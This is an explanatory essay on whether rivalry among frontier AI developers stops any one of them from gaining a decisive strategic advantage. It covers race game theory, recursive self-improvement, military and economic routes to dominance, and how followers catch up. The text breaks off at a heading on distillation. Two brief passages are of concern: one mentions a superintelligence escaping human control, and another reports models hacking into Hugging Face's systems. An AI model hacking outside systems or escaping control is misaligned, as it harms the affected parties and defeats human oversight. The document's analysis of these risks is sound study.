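# Competition and fair-play rules as a check on one AI developer gaining a decisive advantage

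## The claim that rivalry keeps any one AI developer from dominating

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable current AI models. As of October 2026, three American companies lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also in contention. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, trail them but publish many of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

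These companies compete for customers, researchers and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Many people see that competition as a safeguard, because if several developers stay close to one another, no single company or country should be able to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Musk and Sam Altman gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Other writers think the safeguard fails, or works only while AI improves slowly. The dispute is partly about whether a technological lead grows or shrinks, and partly about how competitors behave, since they can also lock one another out, steal, or cut corners on safety.

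### What a decisive advantage is

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared outcome a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. The holder could impose its will on all its rivals together. People who want the United States to race China use other phrases for what Mateusz takes to be the same thing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

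The bar for a decisive advantage is high. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much the stronger side but, in his reading, still failed to get the regime it wanted. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently turned away everyone who tried to make contact. This example is weaker than it seems because, as Mateusz partly concedes, no industrial state has much to gain from subduing the island. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the bar changes over time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also distinguishes the power to destroy other countries from the greater power to govern them, which may require that nobody can strike back, now or later.

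The few years when only the United States had atomic bombs are an obvious test case, but people disagree about what they show. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, opened by *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one participant argued that the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and then rebuilding their stock while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) notes that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage and that the Soviets stole the design. Sole possession of a new weapon may therefore fall short of a decisive advantage, or may give one only to a holder willing to use it early and without scruple.

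Commercial success is different from a decisive advantage. A market leader sells more than its competitors but may lose that position the next year. A monopolist has no serious competitor in some market, so it can raise prices or keep newcomers out, but it still has to obey courts and has no army. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion that Grace opened, roughly estimated that a team with a budget of one billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought it significantly more likely that somebody would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with seizing everyone else's. Another participant objected that world domination does not require half the world's output, since control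 of the right armies, or a talent for theft, might be enough.

Alexander's reasoning is similar to Christiano's. A government that noticed a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act, as the American government did when it kept threatening to break up Microsoft. Both make an exception for a jump in AI ability too fast for any government to respond to. A monopoly may therefore bring a developer closer to a decisive advantage or leave it far from one, and a secret project with no customers could in principle hold such an advantage.

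### The claim and the people who made it

The claim is that several developers work near the frontier at the same time, and none of them can pull away because the others soon discover, buy or copy whatever one of them discovers. On this view, each developer has AI nearly as good as anybody else's, and anyone who tried to dominate would meet rivals who are strong enough, together, to stop it.

The economist Robin Hanson has long defended the claim that no one AI developer would pull away from the rest. In *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list exchange of June 2006, he argued that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, but one person invents so little compared with the whole economy that most innovation comes from ideas shared between people. An AI that improved itself in isolation would face the same limit, and would need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas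 internally to overcome it. In 2014, in a passage that Brundage quotes in a review of Bostrom's book, Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by having many good parts, so "there's no one place to improve it".

Hanson's longest list of reasons, with fifteen items, is in his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the page in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argued, among other things, that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support these assertions less strongly than he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed. On the blog Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan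 Caplan doubted that superintelligence (AI far beyond the ablest people) would come at all, but agreed with Hanson that if it did, it would come gradually and in many places, without a dramatic advantage for whoever moved first.

Hanson was arguing against a scenario in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, builds an AI that outgrows the entire world economy within days to months. Today's frontier developers are larger, and one of them would need a much smaller jump to gain a clear lead over its competitors, though it would still have to contend with governments. Hanson gives strong reasons to doubt that a small team could suddenly take over, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that a rich company could dominate after starting slightly ahead of a few others.

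OpenAI's founders came to the claim because they were worried about Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of the founders discussing over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. According to that account, they decided that a large number would be safer, "providing checks and balances on each other".

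Altman made this case in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes. He said that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. In the same way, he argued, "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. He also said that whatever OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

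This goes further than ordinary competition. A handful of companies that guard their secrets is hardly what the founders meant by "many", so their argument does not automatically apply to the market of 2026. In the May email, Altman also proposed countering a leader he distrusted by entering the race with another contender.

### Where the doubters break the chain

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers who start close together may not stay close. Both expect that AI could take over AI research, so that a developer's lead would help it get further ahead. Bostrom grants that followers copy the leader, and that a government may tax, seize or break up a front-runner. But he thinks a leader far enough ahead might stop its secrets from leaking or sabotage the others.

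Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this claim on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thought a rise over two years would support his case as well as a rise over a week. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years may be difficult, but people have done it. The claim that rivalry prevents dominance therefore assumes, without saying so, that rivals would know about the AI they need to check.

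Alexander, writing in December 2015 just after OpenAI's launch, accepts the founders' reasoning if AI climbs slowly past human ability, because many roughly equal systems would then exist and it would matter who held them. If the climb is quick, little time separates the first useful AI from one that nobody controls, and handing out copies achieves nothing. In his example, Dr Good tests her system until she is confident it is safe, while Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral wins any fair contest. If Dr Good also publishes her work, "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace for the whole field. On this view, extra rivals increase the danger that worries Alexander most, an AI that no one controls.

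In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same worry to states. They report some reasons to doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would keep its advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become dominant, however evenly matched its makers had been.

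### Why two rivals may both race

Even if two developers, A and B, stay level, each must choose between holding back so that safety work can keep up and racing, which means developing as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work. The table scores each outcome for each developer, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

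If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, the expected value to A is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* for racing and 3*p* for holding back. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma and its result an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

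The table shows that when both developers race, they stay level and neither dominates. This is the protection people hope rivalry will provide, but it leaves both worse off than if both had held back. The lopsided outcomes occur when only one holds back. A developer that fears domination therefore has a reason not to slow down by itself, even if it would like everyone to slow down.

The scores depend on the assumption that winning alone is worth having. Mateusz quotes a critic who denies this and speaks of a "suicide race", in which both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. If the lone racer's score fell from 5 to below 3, holding back would become the best reply to a rival who holds back, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. Mutual racing would remain one as well, because against a racer A would still get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The outcome would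 then depend heavily on what each side expects of the other. Mateusz finds little evidence so far for the common claim among American advocates of racing that China will race whatever the United States does, and thinks that an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to answer. The table also has the players choose only once, whereas real developers choose repeatedly and so can use threats and promises that a single round does not allow.

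### Three kinds of foul play

In the table, a developer can choose only its speed. Real competitors have other options, and three of them need separate names because they shift the balance between rivals in different directions.

A developer can extend its lead without improving its models by shutting rivals out. It might sign exclusive contracts for chips, buy promising start-ups, or use its control of an essential product to keep competitors away from customers. Such conduct is a familiar concern of antitrust law, which prohibits monopolising a market and agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

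Copying and stealing, by contrast, help followers catch up. A follower may train its model on a rival model's answers (distillation), hire staff who bring secrets with them, or break in and steal the model itself. The developer who did the work has a fair complaint, but imitation is also one of the main things that stop anyone from getting far ahead, and Bostrom describes it as a headwind for the leader. A strict rule against copying could therefore weaken the check on the leader even as it made the competition fairer.

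The last is breaking a shared safety limit, which harms many people besides the competitors. A developer might skip tests it promised to run, or secretly train a larger model than an agreement allows. In the table, the developer moves from 3 to 5 while its rival still believes both are holding back. Once the rival finds out, it has little reason to keep holding back, since that now earns it 0 and racing would earn it 1.

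## How a lead could grow until it is decisive

When both developers in the table race, they stay level only because they start level. In real races one developer is usually ahead, and a common measure of its lead is lead time, the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader has today. How much a four-month lead matters depends on how far AI advances in four months and on whether the leader can use its advantage against anyone before the gap closes.

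### From months to multiples

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the follower reaches each level of capability *L* months after the leader. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The ratio is larger in the second case because the whole field is moving faster, although the follower is still four months behind. For a given lag, the ratio stays constant as long as *d* does.

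A simple formula for accelerating growth sets capability equal to 1/(time left before a blow-up date), where the blow-up date is when the formula gives infinity. Real capability can't become infinite, so the date only marks where the formula stops being useful. If the leader has *t* months left, a follower four months behind has *t* + 4, and the ratio between their capabilities is (*t* + 4)/*t*. With twelve months left, the ratio is 16/12, or 1.33. With one month left it is 5, and with a week left it is about 18. For most of this period, the leader looks less threatening than one whose capability doubles steadily every four months, because nearly all of the gap opens at the end.

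Steady doubling depends on inputs that grow by a roughly constant factor each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of these inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Staff at frontier developers has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, so developers need a third as much compute each year to train a model of the same ability. At that rate, a developer with a four-month lead is 1.44 times as efficient as its rival. Under a newer estimate of tenfold a year, it would be 2.15 times as efficient. These trends could weaken, since more chips need more electricity and money.

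Accelerating growth depends on the stronger assumption that better AI speeds up AI development by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

Both calculations also assume that the lead stays at four months, and this may matter more than the choice between them. If followers copy faster as everything else speeds up, and the lead and the doubling time both shrink from four months to one, the factor stays at 2. The factors also depend on the scale used. A model that scores sixteen times as high as its rival on one scale may score only twice as high on another, and neither number measures how much harm the model's owner could do.

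### When AI speeds up AI research

Research feedback means AI systems speeding up the research that produces the next AI systems. Many people call it recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe that some people use that phrase for any such feedback, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

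Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into steps. Researchers find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same compute produces a more capable model. That model then helps find the next algorithms. But each discovery tends to make the next one harder, because people find the easy ideas first.

Let *E* be the percentage by which the speed of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If *E* is below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds researchers or chips. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *E* is above 1, every gain brings the next one sooner and the acceleration sustains itself. The blow-up formula has *E* = 2.

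*E* has two parts. One is the direct effect of old ideas on finding new ones, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors that part alone is well below 1. The other is the effect through AI, which is how much efficiency raises capability multiplied by how much capability speeds up discovery, so this part is weaker if either effect is weak. Machines could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns. An intelligence explosion therefore does not necessarily follow from a machine that can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would then "unquestionably" be one.

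Much of the case for expecting acceleration comes from the research group Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagined that AI had completely taken over the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The pace of progress then depends on how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort behind it, a number they call *r*. In the simplest version, with *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, all the later ones together would take less than ten more months. With *r* = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

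Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 quite plausible. Software progress would eventually hit some limit, and in a follow-up Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed how much progress would come before then. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that the episode would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten. At three times the old pace, a developer with a four-month lead would be ahead by what used to be a year of progress.

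The main objection is that AI research needs compute as well as thought, because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for them. Whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments is an open question. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied it using changes in the relative prices of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

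Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to yield much benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most past algorithmic progress helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, once ideas outpace compute, further ideas add nothing until someone builds more compute. They also offer a less discouraging explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept adding compute and so had little reason to look for other kinds.

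AI may also help with only part of the training process. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stops until AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely because AI will almost certainly help more with some parts of training than with others. A spurt could be enough to decide a rivalry, since only the leader would benefit from it until its rivals reached the same stage.

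Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this loop with feedback between research sectors. In a simple simulation tuned to trends in AI progress, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Critics doubt that it will, and that software research will be fully automated.

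### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. From past data they take the first as 1 and the third as 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

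Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of what a point really brings is much cruder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Suppose AI gave engineers no help at that time and now multiplies their output by four, a figure that comes from Anthropic's own staff and that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Each point would then raise output by about 9 per cent, so the loop falls short even on this generous assumption.

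However, it falls short on average, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has risen recently, but almost none that would show how large it is now. In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill review the possible bottlenecks, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

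Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index" of its own work. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

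IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so Anthropic's own product was grading itself. The index also measures the share of work Claude does, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

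People still slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later company study in which AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer them. A developer could remove the review bottleneck at once by no longer reviewing code, so the loop is now restrained partly by caution, and racing makes developers less cautious.

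The best outside evidence so far is a report that METR released on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

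This is compatible with the shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. A company can double its pace by using AI everywhere while adding staff and chips, and still have a feedback loop that would die out if the company stopped adding them. METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

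Readers also have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. If he is right, a leader can keep secret both a better model and a faster way of making the next one. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

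### The dispute over fast and slow growth

People argued about the shape of this growth long before anyone could measure it, and they often confused two questions: how fast AI will improve, and whether the improvement will happen mainly in one place. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson reasoned from the earlier shifts to farming and to industry that the world economy, then doubling about every fifteen years, might come to double every week to every month. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. With monthly doubling, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of 16, so his confidence that nobody would dominate depends on his view that nobody would be four months ahead in everything at once.

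In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky began with the loop. He argued that science had grown for centuries while human brains stayed much the same, and that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would change what had been constant. He compared this with the first atomic pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each generation of neutrons was slightly smaller than the last, but doubled every couple of minutes once the ratio between generations reached about 1.0006. On this picture, *E* only has to rise slightly above 1 for growth to accelerate. Fermi had measured how close his pile was to the threshold, but nobody in 2008 had a comparable measurement for AI. The comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent is a first attempt at one, and Cunningham and colleagues call their own calibration very rough.

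Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defined the opposing view, slow growth, more precisely. Growth is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected slow growth because, before anyone builds an AI that transforms everything, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and the worse one will already be changing the economy.

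People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability point out that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees, though their brains differ only modestly. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build a civilisation. AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every step, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain until the end.

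In Christiano's picture, the change would be visible years ahead and competitors would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, which seems reassuring for anyone who relies on rivalry. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one developer could still gain a decisive lead, because smooth growth can be very fast. If technology as a whole moves ten times as quickly, a four-month lead covers progress that used to take forty months, which is a long time to be behind in weapons. He also thought a leader could extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while still learning from everyone else's.

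The natural reply to Kokotajlo is that imitation speeds up too. If followers also copy ten times faster, the four months shrink to twelve days and the gap is no larger than before. Some imitation surely would speed up, because followers can use their own AI to reconstruct what the leader did, but building a chip factory or a power station would speed up much less. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect warning, but a rival may still be unable to keep up after being warned.

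### What turns capability into power

Even a developer that is sixteen times ahead on some measure of research ability cannot give orders to a rival until it turns that ability into power that other people must submit to.

Weapons are the most direct route to a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and could also defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. If the gains were gradual, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. Deterrents matter because a country that can still destroy an enemy's cities does not have to submit, even if it has lost every battle.

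Rendall and colleagues describe how people imagine AI overcoming nuclear deterrence. AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that one strike could destroy them all, or it might design a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would have to work almost perfectly on the first attempt, against an opponent who is hiding and adapting, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon's doubts about overcoming countermeasures apply most strongly here.

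Cyber operations need no factories, so a leader could use them even if its lead were short. An AI that finds software flaws faster than defenders repair them could steal a rival's research, disable its data centres, or interfere with the systems that carry military orders. Models have already shown the basic ability. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. Disarming a nuclear power would be much harder, because it keeps its most important systems off public networks and can send orders by other means. Rendall and colleagues see a different danger in hidden attacks, which is that a state that does not know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

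Time limits all of these routes. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. If a new weapon takes both sides three years to build, a leader who starts four months ahead fields it only four months before the follower. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader must win within those four months or use them to stop the follower from finishing. The leader would have longer if its AI also sped up production, but an AI that is good at research might not do that. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may well improve much faster at coding, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers than at the messier work that an economy or an army depends on.

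A leader also needs secrecy, because rivals who see a decisive advantage coming have strong reason to interfere before it arrives. Katzke and Futerman think a state could hardly hide a project of the necessary size. The buildings and power lines are visible, but it is much harder to see how fast the AI developed inside is improving.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. It also had by far the world's largest economy, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also refused the terms of a 1946 American proposal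 for international control of atomic energy.

One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The Americans had only about ten bombs in 1946, and their bombers would have needed bases close to Soviet territory to deliver them. Even destroying Moscow would not have given them control of Russia. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, while most American troops had gone home. Few Americans wanted another war, let alone to start one by killing millions of civilians when they had not been attacked.

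The American monopoly also pushed the Soviet Union to catch up. Mateusz treats the Soviet arsenal as a reaction to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had started earlier, with help from spies, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent national project only in August 1945. American intelligence overestimated how long the lead would last, and many officials still expected several more years of it when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

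A lead in AI would differ from the American nuclear lead in several ways, some of which would make it more decisive and others less. Bombs do not help to design better bombs, so the American stockpile grew without speeding up weapons research, whereas AI could help to design better AI. If AI capability doubled every four months, a four-year lead would amount to twelve doublings, a factor of 4,096, but no AI developer is anywhere near four years ahead. AI could also do work that bombs cannot, such as watching a population or running an administration, so a leader would need fewer people to use its advantage. And because AI might disable an opponent without killing large numbers of people, the leader would have weaker moral reasons to hold back.

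Other differences favour the rivals. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, whereas China and Russia have them now. The United States was also the only country with a bomb, while today's leader faces competitors whose AI is not far behind. Theft might also close a gap in AI much sooner. Even with a stolen design, the Soviets needed four years to build reactors and make plutonium, but a stolen model is a computer file that runs as soon as the thief has enough chips. The American nuclear monopoly shows that a long lead in a destructive weapon does not always lead to domination, but it is weak evidence about a technology that improves itself, or about a leader less restrained than the United States was in 1945.

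### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until all others are insignificant in comparison. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this route and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size. If AI and robots can do nearly all work, however, output can be spent on more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate may rise. The essay models this as *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the size at the start, *k* is a constant and *t* is time. The larger economy is the first to reach its blow-up date, when the formula gives infinite output. An economy that starts out twice the size of another is three times as large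 halfway to its blow-up date, and 51 times as large 98 per cent of the way there. In this model the gap grows from an initial difference in size, whereas in the earlier formulas it grew from lead time. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other three-quarters could combine and outgrow it. The leader must therefore start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a leader could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

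No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive, especially in semiconductors, whose production depends on many countries. But if a breakdown in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. Once its economy was growing fast enough, that country might recover its losses within weeks. The threat of a breakdown could also win it a trade deal that kept it on course to outgrow the others.

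Forethought's essay finds the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. Followers can buy, copy or steal what the leader has to discover. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. A German manufacturer might use American AI to convert its existing plant to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make both sides richer. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Competition among the leader's own companies works against such an effort, which is a point in favour of rivalry as a safeguard.

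A bloc of allies might make the effort against countries it distrusts, and American export controls on chips are already a step in that direction. But the members would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 people out of 100 band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Shared ideology or binding commitments might overcome that fear. A single government might also forbid any part of its own country to break away.

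The essay's other route to dominance is seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that seized most of the solar system's resources would dwarf all the others. This could make a country dominant only if a modest initial advantage let it take nearly everything. Otherwise, space would only secure a dominance the country already had. According to the essay, a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but the idea is still "strikingly plausible". Such a company would still be operating on some government's territory, and Christiano's point about confiscation would fully apply to it.

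How far a lead could grow depends largely on how long the leader could keep its methods secret. A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would nearly cease once AIs had replaced human researchers, because no person would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, might then outgrow everyone else, provided that other nations neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. The commenter assumes that it would be easy to stop the AIs themselves from leaking. Forethought's essay expresses less confidence that secrets would hold, and names how fast technology will spread as its largest uncertainty.

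## How rivals catch up, and how long leads have lasted

AI methods have spread quickly so far. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several competitors had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is little better than a guess. Followers can catch up by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers, downloading published weights or stealing secret ones, and sometimes just by learning that something is possible.

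### Papers, staff and proof that it can be done

Every rival can read published research the day it comes out. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But a follower still has to train its own model. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader moved on. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently cannot skip the research by copying others' methods.

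Leaders learn from followers too. DeepSeek has published several techniques for saving compute, and a company with ten times as many chips can also use them. If both sides gain equally from a technique, the ratio between them stays the same. Copying narrows a gap only when the follower gains more from it than the leader, and Epoch doubts that this is true of published research. A leader can end this kind of copying by no longer publishing, and the large developers began to do so years ago. Some time after November 2023, a speaker on the podcast ChinaTalk described their work as "closed-door research".

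Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. That knowledge can reach a competitor in as little time as a notice period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so developers there have to rely on high pay, confidentiality agreements and telling each employee less. According to Epoch, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help China catch up.

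A follower may also need only to know that the leader succeeded. Epoch calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954, which many people had thought impossible. Once one developer has shown that an approach works, others can invest in it without fearing that it leads nowhere. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. To prevent this, a leader would have to keep its success secret, which is hard to do while selling the product.

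### Distillation

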